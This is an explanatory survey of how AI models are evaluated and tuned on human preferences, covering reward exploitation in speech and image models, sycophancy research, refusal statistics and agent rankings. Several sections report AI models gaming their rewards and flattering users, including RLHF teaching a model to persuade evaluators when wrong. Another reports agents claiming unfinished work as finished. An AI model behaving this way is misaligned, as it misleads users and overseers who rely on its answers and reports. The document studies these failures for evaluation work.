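*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean text-to-speech model for call centres, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded speech a recogniser could transcribe accurately and with confidence. Character errors fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the pitch varied less and the delivery became nearly monotone, which listeners noticed.

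In blind comparisons of nine systems, with 27 listeners casting 596 votes, the model's rating fell from 1,150 to 754. On the usual scale, that gap means listeners would choose the original voice in about 91% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Adding a reward for sounding like the right speaker often made the model fail to stop speaking and raised its character error rate to 43%.

Shin and colleagues started again from the original model and used DPO on 200 human preference pairs per round. After two rounds the rating was 1,190, with character errors at 3.60%. With so few votes, the 40-point lead over the original could easily be noise, but the lead over the monotone version is much too large to be noise. A third round reduced errors further, but the rating fell to 1,064. *EmphTTS* (2026) tries an automatic remedy for monotone speech by adding a reward for emphasis to the same kind of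 reinforcement learning.

### Brighter pictures and unrequested people

Image scorers combine faithfulness, composition and appeal into one number, so a generator can make up for a missing object with better lighting. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, warn that tuning can exploit brightness, contrast, saturation and style in this way. In their example, the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3's scores, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

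Kao's team argues for replacing the single score with written rules learned from human choices. A vision-language model generates explanations of why people preferred one picture in each of 256 pairs, then turns these explanations into general rules. A judge estimates the probability that each picture satisfies each rule. A regression gives the most weight to the rules that best predict people's choices and drops those that add little. The process then repeats, using the pairs that the resulting score still ranks wrongly to produce new rules.

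The method needs few labels, and a developer can read the rules and see which one a picture failed. The team reports that generators trained this way did better on two benchmarks than those trained on single-number scorers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) provides some separate support. Written criteria raised three judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 points, and training with the criteria raised a generator's score on GenEval, which checks objects with a detector, from 0.66 to 0.80. A generator can still exploit explicit criteria by learning to draw whatever makes the judge answer yes, and it gains nothing from qualities that no rule mentions.

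### Combining five million votes with a checklist

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Arena, used both kinds of reward in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their preference reward is a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena's image rankings. When they tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev with this reward alone, its pictures were at least as attractive as before but increasingly left out things specified in the prompt.

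The team therefore added a faithfulness reward, which is the share of a prompt's checklist that a vision-language judge marks as satisfied. A constraint reward discourages unrequested additions, but only for prompts that call for strict adherence, such as a spaceship with "no background", because an extra tree may be welcome when the prompt is looser. The program puts the three rewards on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

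The team then examined 205 failures of the tuned model and found two recurring exploits: gibberish lettering, and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style. It built a detector for each. When a detector flags a picture, the program cancels any positive preference reward for it. Unflagged pictures get no extra reward, so the generator can't increase its reward just by avoiding detection.

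Finally, the team averaged the weights of two tuned models, one trained with the detectors and one without. The table shows how often each version beat the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts.

| Rewards used in training | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
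| The same, plus constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus exploit detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Both judges clearly favoured combining preference with faithfulness. The later changes added a further seven points by Gemini's verdicts but only one and a half by GPT-5.4's, which is within the margin of error. When PickScore replaced the Arena preference reward, GPT-5.4 also favoured those changes, by nearly nine points. Gemini's figures are probably too high, because Gemini models wrote the checklists and the team used Gemini's verdicts to choose the best of five saved versions of each model.

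How the detectors entered the reward mattered more than whether they were included. When the team added points for passing them, instead of cancelling the preference reward, the win rate, as judged by Gemini, was only 52.6%. Training the reward model on more votes also raised the win rate, but slowly, from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million.

People then compared the pictures in blind votes on Arena. The final FLUX.2-dev model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133, a gap that corresponds to winning about 60% of decisive comparisons. The other generator, Ideogram-4, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which corresponds to winning about 53%. These votes are the best evidence in the study because they are new human judgments. But they come from the same site and much the same public as the votes used to create the reward, so they don't show whether other groups, such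 as designers, would prefer the new pictures. The team also ran each experiment only once.

### Tests an evaluator can run

The training reward should play no part in the final evaluation, because part of its rise is guaranteed even if the outputs don't improve. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N can win up to N/(N + 1) of comparisons with the starting model when the reward that picked the outputs also judges them. For N = 16 that is 94%. A reward that assigned each notice a fixed random score would produce the same figure without improving the notices. This false gain can be detected with a separate measure, unless that measure has the same biases as the reward, as two scorers trained on the same votes might. The separate measure also stops being independent if developers keep using it to choose which version to release. The company should therefore save one set of prompts and one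 group of passengers for the final evaluation.

A judge from another model family can reveal gains that appear only in one judge's scores, as GPT-5.4 did for FLUX.2-dev. It won't reveal a bias that both families share, such as a bias toward longer outputs. Raychev and colleagues tried a second judge on two of their comparisons, and it preferred the outputs their reference judge had rated higher in 42 of 80 cases. Eighty cases are too few to support a conclusion, and the second judge was also a Qwen3 model.

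To find out when tuning should have stopped, the company can save versions of the notice-writer at several points in training, calculate each one's divergence from the untuned model, and have passengers compare the two models' notices. If the reward keeps rising while the human win rate levels off or drops, tuning has gone too far. Some versions should come from early in training, since the win rate may peak in the first quarter. The main obstacle is the cost of human votes, because reliably telling a 60% win rate from a 55% one takes about 1,500 decisive votes per version. The company might first use an LLM judge to locate the likely peak, then collect its human votes there. This method can also miss a small, well-aimed change that does serious damage while adding little divergence. And if passengers prefer the worse answer, as people may with sycophantic answers, the human win rate will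 rise along with the reward.

Pairwise votes are poor at detecting a loss of diversity, because a voter usually sees only one output from each model. In one of Raychev's runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line, which a reader of one story could not have noticed. An evaluator can catch this by generating several outputs for each of many prompts and counting repeated openings and phrases. Some repetition is normal, so the evaluator also needs the same count from the untuned model at the same sampling settings. These counts miss stories that share a plot but not their wording, and a model can score well on them by writing nonsense. Some sameness is useful in delay notices, because regular passengers learn where to find the number of minutes. It would be more worrying if every notice began to give the same cause, such as a burst water main.

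## Does being preferred mean being better aligned?

New votes from passengers can show that a reward model no longer matches what they like, but not whether the answers they like are accurate, or good for them or anyone else.

The argument for treating preference as evidence of alignment has three premises. Users know what they want better than a developer does. They can compare two answers more easily than they can write down what makes an answer good. Models tuned on such comparisons follow instructions better, as InstructGPT did. If these premises hold, a model that users consistently choose probably behaves more as they intend.

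For many requests the argument works. Someone who wants a shorter delay notice can recognise one. But consider three other people who use the transit company's assistant:

- A passenger misread the timetable, missed the last bus, and asks whether the company is to blame. One reply says that anyone would have been confused, and the other points out the mistake. The passenger wants comfort now and also wants to catch the bus tomorrow. A vote cast right after the reply may reflect only the first wish.
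- Another passenger asks whether route 9 stops at the hospital on Sundays, and the assistant confidently gives the wrong answer. The passenger wants the truth but can't tell which of two replies contains it, so the comparison is no longer easy in the way that matters.
- An angry passenger asks for a driver's home address. This passenger knows exactly what they want and can easily see which reply provides it, and the model that follows instructions best does the most harm. All three premises hold, but the driver has no vote.

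There is evidence that people vote much as these cases suggest. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true and false answers to questions on subjects such as health and law. Most participants also saw some refusals. On a five-point scale, true answers satisfied them about 0.75 points more than false ones, so they could partly tell the difference. But they were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Refusals averaged only about 1.2 for satisfaction when the system gave no reason. All the questions had known answers, so a refusal was never the best possible reply. A system's refusals also didn't make people rate its other answers as more accurate.

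Preference ratings can also fail to reflect an improvement in accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that tuning on an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Rewarding correct answers directly made the model more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model trained this way learned to give the right answer without a convincing explanation, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

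Voters also penalise refusals on ethical grounds. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. The ethical penalty was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive, and some of it is presumably deserved, because models also refuse harmless requests. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that LLM judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did.

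### The update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had begun validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

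The update's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, which tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the model.

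The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. One measure in the A/B test was therefore closely related to something the model had been trained to raise, so a good result was weak evidence of anything else. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and published no test scores or experiments that would let outsiders check it.

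OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

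### How much do people like flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the appeal of flattery and its effects. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

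People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who used those ratings to choose between the models would have picked the one that left people less willing to make up.

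Cheng's team had no neutral model, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the comparison doesn't show whether people liked the flattery or just disliked disapproval. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

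### Is preference tuning to blame?

If raters like agreement, a reward model can learn to reward it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what should happen next. Suppose a user states a false belief and the untuned model agrees with it with probability p. For light tuning, they show that:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

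β is how strongly tuning optimizes for the reward. If p, the share of answers that agree with the user, is 20%, β is 1, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average than correcting ones, agreement rises by 8 points to 28%. If p is only 1%, agreement rises by just half a point, so tuning has much less effect on a model that already gives the right answer almost every time. If correcting answers score higher, tuning reduces sycophancy.

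To test whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher, the team took many prompts containing a mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. A language model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised version.

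Shapira's team also conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistake. Arena votes and thumbs-up ratings are both collected this way. The team did not test the conjecture in this study, but it is a reason to use independent raters, even though users know best what they meant to ask.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preference tuning for sycophancy. It reports three sycophancy tests on three small open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change works out at about a quarter of a point. Most of the increase in sycophancy usually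 came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. On a test of advice, for example, supervised fine-tuning raised Tülu 3's sycophancy score from 47.5% to 74.5%, and the score was 73.7% after preference tuning.

This seems to conflict with the study by Blank and colleagues, in which DPO more than doubled how often OLMo 3 gave in to a wrong user. In the most similar test by Yang and colleagues, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. That test used up to four increasingly forceful objections, and the supervised model already gave in so often that DPO may have had less room to raise the rate.

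The study doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a source of sycophancy. Much of the supervised data came from commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that earlier tuning. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data also activated the model's internal sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did. Still, a developer who checks for sycophancy only before and after preference tuning could miss most of it.

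### What to measure besides preference

An evaluator can measure factual accuracy by splitting answers into claims and checking each one. Precision is the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant facts it includes. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares models' conclusions with those of recent medical reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.45. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had slightly higher recall, at 0.46, but a precision of only 0.28, so a reader who valued thoroughness might not notice how much of its answer was wrong.

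**Refusals.** A model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request, so evaluators need to test harmful and harmless requests separately. They also have to decide what counts as refusing. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, models refused 30.2% of the time counting only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond were included. On identical prompts, refusal rates for individual models ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Judging whether either extreme is good or bad requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

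**Calibration.** A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. One common measure of the error is:

calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of answers × |stated confidence − share correct|)

Suppose the assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are correct. It is overconfident by 15 points on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second, so its calibration error, averaged by group size, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, for example if it answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and says it is 50% sure.

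The three sycophancy tests in Yang's study measure different things. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after an objection. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with users who have described themselves and their opinions. ELEPHANT counts replies to personal-advice questions that validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

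A high score on these sycophancy tests doesn't always indicate a fault in the model. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy, so removing all warmth would look ideal. Tests that only record whether a model changes its answer can't distinguish giving in from accepting good evidence. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), researchers usually rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perception of sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends asking a model the same question in the role of users with opposite views, and scoring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

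Suppose the transit company tests two versions of its assistant. In this invented example, higher is better on every row.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other version | 60% | 40% |
| Factual claims that are correct | 92% | 90% |
| Harmful requests declined | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98% | 92% |
| Calibration (100 minus the error in points) | 90 | 90 |
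| Correct answers kept when the user objects | 70% | 88% |

If the win rate counts for 40% of the total and each of the other measures for 12%, A scores 75.6 and B scores 70.6. If the win rate counts for 20% and the others for 16% each, both score 80.8. With equal weights, B is slightly ahead.

None of these totals shows that A grants four times as many harmful requests as B, or that it abandons 30% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with B's 12%. A's more pleasant replies offset both failings in the totals. The company could instead set a minimum for each measure, such as declining 90% of harmful requests, and use the win rate to choose only among versions that pass. It would still have to choose the minimums, but anyone could see and dispute them.

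### Whose preferences count?

Different users can want different things. Suppose the company tests replies that include a picture of a route map. Of 100 raters, 80 can see the map, and 56 of them prefer the reply that has it. The other 20 use screen readers, which can't read the picture, and 18 of them prefer the reply without it. The map reply still wins by 58 votes to 42.

Tuning can make the problem worse. A reward model trained on the pooled votes, with no data on who cast them, gives the map reply a slightly higher score. Strong optimisation for that score can then make the assistant send a map nearly every time, even though only 58% of the votes favoured it.

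Reporting results by group would reveal the disagreement, but it takes more raters. With only 20 screen-reader users, the margin of error could be as large as 22 points. To reduce it to 10 points, the company would need about 96 independent votes from each group, and the number of groups grows quickly if it also separates people by age or language.

Collecting more votes wouldn't settle how to combine the groups. Weighting each person equally gives the map reply 58%, while weighting each group equally gives it 40%. The company might also reject any reply that a group can't use, whatever its average. Someone has to choose between these rules, and using a plain win rate implicitly gives the larger group more weight.

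A company can sometimes give different users different replies instead of choosing one for everyone, which is why researchers test reward models on cultural and personal preferences. OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised users more control. This works for route maps but is a poor remedy for sycophancy, because many people will pick the assistant that flatters them.

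### Judging answers against human rights

Evaluators can also judge answers against a published standard instead of by preference. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles, put them to four models between November 2025 and February 2026, and judged the 4,496 answers.

| Model | Aligned | Partly aligned | Misaligned | No usable answer |
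|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 15% | 36% | 0% |
| Fanar 2 | 50% | 27% | 10% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45% | 13% | 42% | 0% |

The misaligned answers usually appealed to efficiency, safety or consent, and rarely rejected a right openly. For example, ChatGPT accepted medical experiments on a death-row prisoner who volunteers, on the grounds of autonomy. A rater might well find such an answer balanced and thoughtful, though Raad's team didn't ask users which answers they preferred.

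When the standard is a published norm, readers can inspect it, but annotators still have to interpret it. The two annotators agreed on 82% of a sample of 270 answers (a weighted kappa of 0.80), but they had written the questions together, so this doesn't show that independent human rights lawyers would agree with them. Some labels are debatable. For example, the annotators marked answers as misaligned for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible death threats but committed no violence, although the Declaration forbids *arbitrary* detention and such threats are a crime in many countries.

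The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the 42% for Grok is not an estimate of how often it undermines rights in ordinary use. Language models reproduced the clear labels fairly well, with a weighted F1 score of up to 0.90, but their labels for borderline answers differed. Given the same instructions and only two possible labels, GPT-4o mini labelled 62% of the partly aligned answers misaligned, while a Fanar model labelled 91% of them aligned.

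### Would better preferences close the gap?

Defenders of preference tuning can reply that these failures come from asking people too soon or giving them too little information. A passenger who could check the timetable wouldn't choose the wrong answer about route 9. Someone who saw how flattery affected their friendships might stop choosing it. On this view, developers should keep learning from preferences but collect better ones.

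The reply is fairly convincing for factual errors. Participants in Nahar's study preferred true answers to false ones when they could partly tell them apart, so giving raters sources, tools and more time should help them choose the true ones. It may not make raters value an honest "I don't know", since the participants disliked refusals even more than answers they doubted.

The evidence on longer-term preference is less encouraging. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal matters with an assigned model every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic model kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. By the end they were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). OpenAI's plan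 to weight long-term satisfaction might therefore miss the problem if OpenAI only asks people later how satisfied they are with the assistant, without also asking about the rest of their lives.

Three weeks is a short time, and the effect was small. Defenders could also say that these participants still lacked the relevant information, since nobody had shown them the results and asked them to choose again. That experiment would be worth running. But if "informed preference" comes to mean what people would want if they knew everything relevant, no vote can measure it directly. Developers would have to work out what such people would choose, which may be as hard as specifying what makes an answer good. Comparisons were supposed to make that specification unnecessary.

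Better information doesn't help when an angry passenger asks for the driver's address, because the passenger could know all the consequences, think about it for a month and still want it. Counting the driver's preferences as well would give the right answer, but the company would first have to decide who is affected by a reply and how much their wishes should count against the user's.

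## How do developers use these evaluations in real applications?

Developers evaluate models to make decisions, and a measure that suits one decision can be nearly useless for another. For example, a win rate helps the transit company choose between two training runs, but the company can't use it to tell whether last night's complaints justify withdrawing the model.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Cost of an error | When people should check |
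|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a training run | Win rate on the product's own prompts | Weeks of work on the weaker model | For the last two or three candidates |
| Picking among outputs at run time | A score that ranks outputs for one prompt | A bad reply, repeated for similar requests | When the model or the scorer changes |
| Filtering training data | A quality score for each example | A bias that the next model learns | Before each training run, on kept and discarded examples |
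| Routing a request to a model | Success and cost for each type of request | Overpaying for easy requests or failing hard ones | When any of the models changes |
| Approving a release | Separate minimums for accuracy, safety and completed tasks | Harm to many users at once | Before every release |
| Watching a released product | Completed tasks, complaints and repeat contacts | A fault that continues unnoticed | Every week, and after every serious complaint |

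The last column is a rule of thumb. A product that changes often or could injure someone needs more checking.

### When one metric both chooses and judges

Developers usually use automatic metrics for filtering and run-time selection because there are too many outputs for people to read. This becomes a problem when developers then use the same metric to evaluate the result. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference and studies it in machine translation.

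Researchers trained copies of a small model on 80,000 translations from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three learned metrics. Filtering beat random choice on nearly every measure. But each filtered model scored best on the metric used to filter its data, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

Selecting outputs at run time caused more distortion. A model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and the learned metric COMET selected one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, which would normally mean that people almost certainly preferred the new system. But two older measures, which count characters or words shared with a reference translation, fell by about four points. Switching to another learned metric may not help, because selecting translations with one called BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores.

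WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs the field's main competition, has become more cautious for this reason. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used metrics to choose their outputs, and said that a human ranking would replace it. For the 2026 competition, WMT planned to have people evaluate nearly every system instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones (WMT, 2026).

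### Machine translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the standard method for human evaluation of translations. A professional translator marks each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. These marks show developers what to fix, which a preference vote does not. A program then adds up penalty points for the errors, so lower scores are better. If a major error adds five points and a minor one adds one, a translated delay notice that says ten minutes instead of twenty (major) and has an awkward verb (minor) scores 6.

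Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers train neural networks to predict the experts' scores. MetricX, for example, scores a translation from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). These learned metrics can overlook omissions. *M^2PO* (2025) found that two of them became much less reliable when the test included fluent translations that left out part of the original.

#### Combining metrics

Different metrics have different weaknesses, so Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024), in *MetaMetrics*, combined them. Their simplest version puts every metric on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum:

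combined score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here each m is a metric's score and each w is its weight. A search program tries a set of weights, measures how well the combined scores correlate with human ratings, and uses the result to choose which weights to try next. A second version replaces the sum with decision trees, which can learn, for instance, that one metric is informative only when another's score is low.

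On WMT's 2023 data, the tree version had an average correlation of 0.825 with expert ratings, the same as the best existing metric and slightly below the 0.827 of a plain weighted average of the same kinds of metric. It was more useful for judging summaries with older metrics that were individually weak, where its correlation was 0.210, compared with 0.159 for a weighted average.

*Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues, 2026) compared newer combinations of metrics with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on WMT's 2025 data. The best combination was slightly more accurate at ranking translations of the same sentence (about 0.58 against 0.56), while Gemini was better at ranking whole systems (0.85 against 0.79). A developer might therefore use the combination to pick outputs and Gemini to choose between training runs. Varying the weights by sentence type did not improve the best combination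 further.

#### Does tuning on a metric satisfy experts?

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) allows a fairly direct check on training with MetricX. The team trained Gemma 3, an open language model, on translations that MetricX had helped select, then used reinforcement learning with MetricX among the rewards. Professional translators marked the results for ten language pairs, and the same translator marked every system's version of a given document. The expert column below averages their published scores.

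| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET (higher is better) | Expert MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.9 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.9 |

Tuning the larger model improved its translations. Experts gave it better scores on seven language pairs and about the same on two, but it got worse on Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names. In the automatic test, its MetricX scores, where lower is better, had improved on all 55 pairs and fallen by 24% on average, while the experts' penalties fell by about 9%.

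The smaller model's results are more concerning. It scores better on both metrics than the untuned model more than twice its size, but the experts rated it worse on seven of the ten pairs. COMET gave the same ranking as MetricX even though it wasn't one of the training rewards. The automatic and expert tests used different texts and languages, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a company that relied on those metrics to replace the large model with the small one could have made its translations worse.

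Amazon's translation team had human corrections of translations produced by older, weaker systems. Even after correction, these translations are often worse than what the current model writes, so DPO can teach the model to imitate worse translations. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective to lower the probability of both the old translation and its correction, with a stronger push on the old translation. The objective also penalises the model if its own original answer becomes less likely.

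An LLM judge checked English-to-Hindi translations on seven criteria. The share that passed all seven rose by 14.9 percentage points, while DPO brought no gain. Professional translators then checked 2,000 passages and found a similar rise of 13.8 points. But the judge put the gain in fluency at 16.5 points, while the translators put it at 37.3. Both found that accuracy fell, by 5.4 points according to the judge and 3.5 according to the translators. Losing some accuracy for better fluency may be acceptable in product descriptions but would be bad in medical instructions.

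### Health

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics that assign points to each criterion, with negative points for harmful content. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

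Suppose a patient has missed a blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two. A hypothetical rubric might give 8 points for advising against a double dose and 4 for asking which medicine it is, and deduct 6 for telling the patient to stop the treatment. A reply that does all three gets 6 out of 12, or 50%, even though stopping the treatment could do real harm. The survey also reports that models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

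GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This supports using GPT-4.1 as a grader, but it doesn't establish that the criteria are right or that patients would be better off. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, uses two graders, one of them trained under physicians' supervision, and gives no credit to a reply that covers too few of the criteria.

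The choice of criteria changes how far apart models appear. In OpenAI's results for its older models, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and o3 scored 59.8%. On a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, they scored 88.7% and 92.8%.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and a score that adjusts for length. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside the product ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The product scored about 11 points higher than the model alone, which is a reason to test the product as well as the model.

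These scores don't estimate how often a model is right in ordinary practice. About a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. OpenAI also built the test, and its own product came first, but outside researchers use it too, for example in *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests.

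By June 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's free default, performed about as well as the company's frontier models on its own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In September, OpenAI added MentalHealthBench, a benchmark developed with more than 80 mental health experts. OpenAI says in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship.

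### Coding and agents

Arena's front-end coding ranking relies on people comparing two web pages made by AI. They can see which page looks better, but may not notice that one page's booking form never saves the booking. Arena's agent ranking tries to measure whether people got their work done.

Arena gives each agent session a randomly chosen main model, which decides which tools to use. At launch, the ranking combined five signals:

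- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the agent's response to a correction satisfies the user
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Because the assignment is random, differences between models shouldn't reflect who chose them. For each signal, Arena subtracts the average result across models from one model's result, then averages the differences into a "net improvement". For example, if users approved 70% of one model's tasks and 58% of tasks on average, that model's net improvement on that signal would be 12 points.

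In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) seventh for text but first for agents, with a net improvement of 27.4%, compared with 19.1% for the second-placed model. The text ranking would have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model to carry out tasks.

Even the agent ranking doesn't independently check that a task is complete, because its first three signals depend on what the user believes and its last two concern the agent's technique. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished, and a user may then click "approve". In October it introduced a separate index for deceptive completion and unauthorised actions, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). It also revised the agent signals on 18 November, so rankings from before and after that date may not be comparable.

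Developers can also use agent results to route requests between models. One of Arena's lists gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net improvement of 20.35% at $6.17 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol 13.72% at $0.75. If that 6.6-point gap were a difference in success rate, the extra $5.42 would be worth paying only when a failed task costs more than about $82. This is a rough guide because net improvement mixes several signals. The developer would also need separate figures for easy and hard requests, because an overall average can't show which requests to send to the expensive model.

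### Testing on live users

In an A/B test, developers randomly give some users the old version of a product and others the new one, then compare the outcomes. They should assign versions by user rather than by message, so that nobody switches between them, and choose the main outcome before looking at the results.

Task completion is usually the best outcome to measure if a program can verify it. Return visits are harder to interpret, since a user may come back because the assistant was useful or because its first answer was wrong. Complaints point to serious faults but are rare, so detecting a change in them takes more users. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a change, developers need about 6,000 users per version if task completion rises from 80% to 82%, and about 70,000 per version if complaints fall from 0.5% to 0.4%.

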